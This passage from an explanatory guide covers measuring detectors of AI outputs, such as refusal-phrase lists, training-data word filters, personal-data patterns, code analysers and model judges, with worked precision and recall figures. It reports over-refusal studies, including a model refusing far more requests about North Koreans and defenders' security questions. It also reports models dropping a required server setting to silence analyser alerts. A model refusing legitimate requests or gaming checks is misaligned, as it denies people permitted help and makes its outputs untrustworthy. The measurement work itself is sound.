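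No pattern can separate the two replies in the "who asks" row, because they are identical. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in computer security, based on 2,390 requests from students who were defending networks against professional attackers in a competition. A defender who wants to know how malware stays on a machine asks in the same words as an attacker. A checker needs information from outside the text to tell them apart. The clinic could use the patient's record to build a separate automaton for each patient, as it would for a rule that depends on the prompt.

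Some harms appear only when someone compares many outputs. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models questions such as how they would feel about renting a room to a person with a given nationality and mental health history. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. A checker that examines one reply at a time can't detect this difference, even if it judges every reply correctly. But a pattern can still count each group's refusals, and an ordinary calculation can then compare the rates.

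### Counting false alarms and misses

To measure how well a pattern fits its purpose, the clinic needs verdicts from people:

1. Draw a random sample of outputs from real use, leaving out any that helped someone write the pattern.
2. Write down what counts as unacceptable, with some borderline examples.
3. Have two people label each output without seeing the pattern's verdict or each other's labels.
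4. Measure how often they agree, and settle the disputed cases.
5. Run the pattern on the sample and compare its verdicts with the labels.

Suppose the clinic does this for 10,000 outputs:

| | Pattern flags it | Pattern passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Acceptable | 200 (false alarms) | 9,750 | 9,950 |
| Total | 240 | 9,760 | 10,000 |

**Recall** is the share of unacceptable outputs that the pattern flags, here 40/50, or 80 per cent. **Precision** is the share of flagged outputs that are unacceptable, here 40/240, or 16.7 per cent. The pattern flags 2.4 per cent of outputs, nearly five times the true violation rate of 0.5 per cent. Anyone who knows the precision and recall can correct the flagged rate:

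true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall = 2.4% × 0.167 / 0.8 = 0.5%

The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure when violations are rare. This pattern is right about 97.9 per cent of outputs, but a pattern that flags nothing would be right about 99.5 per cent. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

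Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example it is only 0.27.

Precision also depends on how common violations are. If one output in ten were unacceptable, and the pattern still flagged 80 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest, its precision would be about 82 per cent. A test set in which violations are more common than in ordinary use therefore overstates a pattern's precision.

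Labelling only the 240 flagged outputs saves work, but it gives the precision and not the recall, because all ten misses are among the 9,760 outputs that nobody looks at. The clinic would find 40 violations and might conclude that there were no others.

A small sample of the unflagged outputs gives a poor estimate of recall. If reviewers label 200 of them, they have about an 81 per cent chance of finding no violations. If they find none, the 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate among unflagged outputs is 1.5 per cent, which allows for about 145 misses and a recall as low as 22 per cent. It's more efficient to run a second detector, such as a wider pattern or a language model, and label the outputs that only it flags. The clinic still needs to label a random sample of the outputs that neither flags, and to weight each labelled output by how many unlabelled ones it represents.

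### Refusal phrases

Researchers who study when models refuse requests often have to sort thousands of replies. A common shortcut is to count a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list, such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry, but". This rule is a regular specification, like the clinic's ban on patient numbers.

In 2023, Röttger and colleagues labelled the models' replies by hand because refusals take many forms, which vary by model. Nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals were the same short sentence, while other models' refusals were often long and varied. A list of refusal phrases that works for one model may therefore miss many refusals from another, which would distort a comparison between them.

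Later studies have compared phrase lists with human labels:

- *SORRY-Bench* (2024) used 4,400 labelled replies to unsafe requests. Some requests were in other languages or in code.
- *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) used 50 replies to harmful instructions.
- Campbell and colleagues used 200 replies to the students' security questions.
- *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used replies to the XSTest requests. Three people labelled 450 replies, and the comparison covers the 401 on which they agreed.

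Three of the studies also tested a language model trained to classify replies:

| Study | κ for the phrase list | κ for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| *SORRY-Bench* | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Campbell and colleagues | 0.60 | not tested |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The accuracy figures in *Beyond a Single Direction* imply that its phrase list found only 36 per cent of the refusals but had no false alarms. Campbell and colleagues' patterns flagged 100 of the 200 replies as refusals, while people counted 70. The two disagreed on 40 replies, which means the patterns had 35 false alarms and 5 misses. These patterns are broader and include warnings such as "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain.

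The patterns have a recall of 93 per cent in this sample, but that may not hold for the whole study. The paper calls the sample random, yet the patterns flagged 50 per cent of it and 12.2 per cent of all 2,390 replies. If the sample was instead half flagged and half unflagged replies, scaling it up to the full set would give about 189 correct flags and 105 misses, a recall of only 64 per cent. The true refusal rate would then be about 12.3 per cent, so the reported rate would not be the upper bound that Campbell and colleagues take it to be.

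A detector's error rate also depends on how a refusal is defined. *SORRY-Bench* doesn't count a reply as a refusal if it opens with "I'm sorry" and then gives the requested help, but a phrase list will usually flag it as one. People also disagree about mixed replies. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators gave the same label to 95.8 per cent of 500 items, but agreed on only about 49 per cent of partial refusals. If people can't agree on the right label, a detector's error rate on those replies has no definite value.

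*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) still uses a phrase list to count refusals of harmless requests. It defends this choice by citing an earlier comparison in which a phrase list closely matched the judgements of three annotators, and by pointing out that other researchers can reproduce the result exactly. It also found that the list works less well for base models, which haven't yet learned to follow instructions and don't reliably use the standard phrases. For one such model, the list gave a refusal rate of 0.4 per cent, while a trained classifier gave 3.2 per cent.

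### Word lists for training text

Developers also use word lists to filter training text. The best-known case is C4, a large collection of web pages. Its creators removed every page that contained a word from a list originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting offensive searches. The list includes words such as "sex", which also occur in medical and legal writing.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this filter. Only about 31 per cent of the removed documents it examined belonged to groups that were mostly sexual in content. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The filter also removed 42 per cent of the documents that an automatic classifier labelled as African American English and 32 per cent of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those labelled as White-aligned English.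 These rates are estimates, because the dialect classifier makes errors.

An overall precision figure would hide this difference because it doesn't show whose text the filter wrongly removed. So anyone who filters text by a word list should measure the errors separately for each group of writers.

Later work suggests that learned filters don't solve the problem. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) cites a 2021 study that removed text rated toxic by Perspective, a trained classifier. That filter also disproportionately removed text by and about marginalised groups. *Data Caricatures* (2025) re-examined C4 with the original word list and looked for African American Language in 12 training collections. It found that most of the automatic filters it tested were more likely to keep mainstream White English than African American Language. Some newer collections select text for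 its educational value instead, but that also leaves out much everyday language. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes word lists as a popular way to filter training text.

Kashif and colleagues tested a similar list, a dictionary of hateful words called HurtLex, on model outputs. It flagged 85 to 90 per cent of replies that weren't refusals, even after they removed its worst entry. The entries responsible included "disorder" and "political", which are hard to avoid in replies about mental health and nationality.

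### Patterns for personal data

Patterns work best for data with a fixed format. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared four ways of removing personal details from 100 documents. The documents contained 900 personal values, 100 of each of nine types, and 600 business terms that the programs were supposed to keep.

| Design | Personal values found | Business terms kept | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
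| Patterns only | 88.9% | 100% | 0.2 ms |
| Presidio, a tool that uses a language-processing model | 100% | 100% | 37.6 ms |
| Patterns and a model | 100% | 100% | 30.2 ms |
| A faster version of that combination | 100% | 100% | 13.5 ms |

The patterns found every value of eight types and missed every value of the ninth, the names of people given as references. The 88.9 per cent is therefore an average of perfect and zero recall, and it would change with the mix of data. The pattern-only design found the names of the people the documents were about, but it had been given those names in advance. A stranger's name has no distinctive format, so no practical pattern can recognise it.

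The perfect scores also call for some caution. If the 100 references' names count as independent cases, the true miss rate for such names could still be as high as about 3 per cent, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit. The business terms survived partly because the designers had given the programs a list of terms to leave alone.

False alarms are a bigger problem for loosely defined formats. *mOSCAR* (2024), a collection of documents and images, published its patterns for removing personal data. Its passport pattern matches any string of 6 to 15 capital letters and digits. Applied to one word at a time, it flags "HOSPITAL". As printed, the patterns have anchors at both ends, so when applied to a whole document, they would match only if the matching string were the entire document.

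*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched ten training collections for email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. It used extra rules to remove common false alarms, such as book numbers that look like phone numbers, and then checked a sample of the matches by hand to estimate precision. It didn't estimate recall, and it acknowledges that many kinds of personal information have no format for a pattern to match. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) also matches a regular expression and then filters the matches with further rules.

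Whether information is sensitive can depend on a combination of facts. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026) counts a text only if it contains both sensitive content and an identifiable person's name. Its program for finding names had a recall of 95.1 per cent and a precision of 86.6 per cent on a labelled collection. Many of the names it missed were fictional or didn't refer to a particular person, so the misses were less serious than a reader would assume from the recall alone.

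### Patterns for insecure code

Static analysers look for faults in a program without running it. Two widely used ones, Bandit and Semgrep, match patterns against the structure of the code, and CodeQL also tracks how data moves through it. These patterns can express more than regular expressions can, but they still describe how code looks, whereas security depends on what an attacker can do with it.

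*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), a benchmark from Meta, used its own pattern-based detector to find faults in model-written code. Its researchers labelled 50 pieces of this code in each programming language and found that the detector had a precision of 96 per cent and a recall of 79 per cent. This early result was encouraging, but they had built the test prompts from code in which the same detector had found faults, so the test favoured faults it could recognise.

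Newer tests give lower figures. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared two analysers with human reviewers' labels on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Each program came from a task designed to test for one weakness, and the reviewers looked only for that weakness. They found it in 39 per cent of the programs.

| Flagged by | Recall | Precision |
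|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both | 30% | 76% |

Similar overall pass rates are weak evidence that a pattern identifies the right outputs. Semgrep passed 60 per cent of the programs and the reviewers passed 61 per cent, but Semgrep had about 200 false alarms and about 200 misses, which cancelled out in the total.

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, used three benchmarks with different ways of deciding whether a program is secure. SecEvalPlus runs security tests, BaxBench attacks the running program, and for RiskyPy they used a language model as judge. These are the results for working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, with a program counted as flagged if Semgrep or Bandit raised an alert:

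| Benchmark | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

The recall of 93.8 per cent on RiskyPy is high partly because the benchmark includes only tasks for which an analyser had flagged a sample solution, and the analysers flagged nearly all of the new solutions too. On BaxBench, the flagged programs were slightly less likely to be insecure than working programs in general (38.6 against 41.0 per cent), so a flag was no evidence of insecurity. On SecEvalPlus, many of the weaknesses have no recognisable form in the code. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) studies the gap between analysers' results and actual security by trying to exploit programs that have passed static analysis.

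Whether an alert is a false alarm can depend on context. BaxBench requires each program to accept connections from other machines, but a Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this, causing a common false alarm. When Lunghi and colleagues passed the alerts to models as the models wrote code, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first.

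Analysers also measure security less reliably once a model has used their alerts to revise its code. On RiskyPy, feedback from analysers significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but the independent judge found a significant gain in the share of working, secure programs in only two. Suresh and colleagues' bounds for insecure code also depend on a detector of this general type.

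### Repairing or narrowing the pattern

Some errors are easy to fix. Kashif and colleagues repeated their study with questions about what action to take, and searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't". The search first found 71 refusals but missed 20 others because they contained a curved apostrophe instead of a straight one. All 20 were refusals of requests about North Koreans, so the error hid most of the difference between the groups. Normalising the apostrophes raised the measured refusal rate for North Koreans from 1.15 to 1.76 times the rate for Americans.

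They also found that HurtLex flagged every refusal, because their program split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is in the dictionary. After they removed that entry, the share of refusals flagged fell to between 21 and 25 per cent. In both cases, someone could trace the error to a particular symbol or word, correct it, and rerun the check on the old outputs.

Wider patterns catch more paraphrases and misspellings but usually raise more false alarms, as the two refusal lists with opposite errors illustrate. The clinic should decide which error is worse before it widens a pattern. The clinic can tolerate many false alarms if a person reviews every flagged reply, but if the program blocks flagged replies automatically, each false alarm may deprive a patient of useful advice.

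Adding a second detector can improve either precision or recall, depending on how the clinic combines the results. If the clinic flags only the outputs that both detectors flag, precision usually rises, but recall can't. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, requiring both analysers to agree gave 76 per cent precision but only 30 per cent recall. If the clinic flags everything that either detector flags, recall can't fall. For the same two analysers, recall would be 58 per cent and precision about 50 per cent.

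*ZeroFalse* (2025) has a language model recheck an analyser's alerts, which takes little compute because the model checks only the flagged code. In the example of 10,000 outputs, a model would check 240. If it cleared 90 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 5 per cent of the real violations, precision would rise from 16.7 to about 66 per cent, while recall would fall from 80 to 76 per cent. The ten violations that the pattern missed would remain undetected. To find those, the second detector must also check unflagged outputs, as the combined designs in *Redacting Personal Data* do when they search for names.

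A claim that covers only what the pattern checks can stand as written. Whether "None of these replies contained PT- and six digits" is true doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about privacy. Claiming that "These replies protected patients' privacy" also requires evidence about names, addresses and unusual illnesses. Likewise, a report can soundly say that Semgrep raised no alert, but it can't conclude from that alone that the code is secure.

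For some requirements, the pattern and the intention are the same. If another program reads the clinic's first line and accepts only OK or REFER, a reply that matches the first-line pattern has the layout the program needs. The match does not show whether OK was the right advice.

### Comparing patterns with model judges

A language model used as a judge reads the whole reply, so it can recognise quotation, negation and paraphrase, often in several languages. On refusals, judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge matched the settled human label for 95 of 100 replies. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), two reviewers checked 200 verdicts on whether a model had helped, deflected or refused, with κ values of 0.89 and 0.93.

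Judges do worse on vaguer questions. The same judge in *Blind Refusal* had κ values of 0.50 to 0.59 when it decided whether a request involved harm and whether a reply engaged with the user's reasons. It gave too many "yes" answers, but at least 96 per cent of its "no" answers were correct. The panel of three judges in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found all 20 refusals in a set of 50 replies but also flagged five other replies, for a precision of 80 per cent. The human annotators had disagreed about all five.

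Experts sometimes disagree about what counts as secure, and no pattern or judge can settle that. Two software engineering experts who labelled 50 RiskyPy programs for Lunghi and colleagues agreed on only 66 per cent of them, mainly because one was stricter. The model judge agreed with each expert more often than they agreed with each other, on 74 and 72 per cent of the programs.

A judge's errors are harder to predict than a pattern's. Kashif and colleagues gave four small models the same 63 refusals and the same instructions for detecting bias, and the models flagged 1.6, 14.3, 85.7 and 98.4 per cent of the refusals. A judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. In *SORRY-Bench*, asking Llama-3-70B to reason step by step before judging lowered its κ from 0.72 to 0.32, and some models refused to judge unsafe material. These are small or old models, and current ones should do better. But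 *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) still calls judges unreliable for finding security faults, because their verdicts vary with the prompt and the context.

Judges' verdicts are also harder to reproduce. A company can change or withdraw the model behind a judge, and Lunghi and colleagues note that the models they used through online services gave varying outputs even at temperature 0. If the clinic runs an open-weight judge itself, no company can change or withdraw the model, and its outputs vary less. *SORRY-Bench* tested open-weight judges partly for reproducibility, and chose a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters for its balance of efficiency and accuracy. That model agreed with people slightly more than GPT-4o did (κ of 0.81 against 0.79) and ran in a fraction of the time.

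Software can list the shortest strings a pattern accepts, or find a string that one version of the pattern accepts and another rejects. With a judge, by contrast, the clinic can only test examples and estimate an error rate.

A pattern's recall can change when the model changes, even though the pattern always classifies a given reply the same way. A phrase list that matches nearly every refusal from one version of the assistant may miss most refusals from the next if the new version words them differently. The clinic therefore needs newly labelled outputs after each change of model, even if the pattern hasn't changed.
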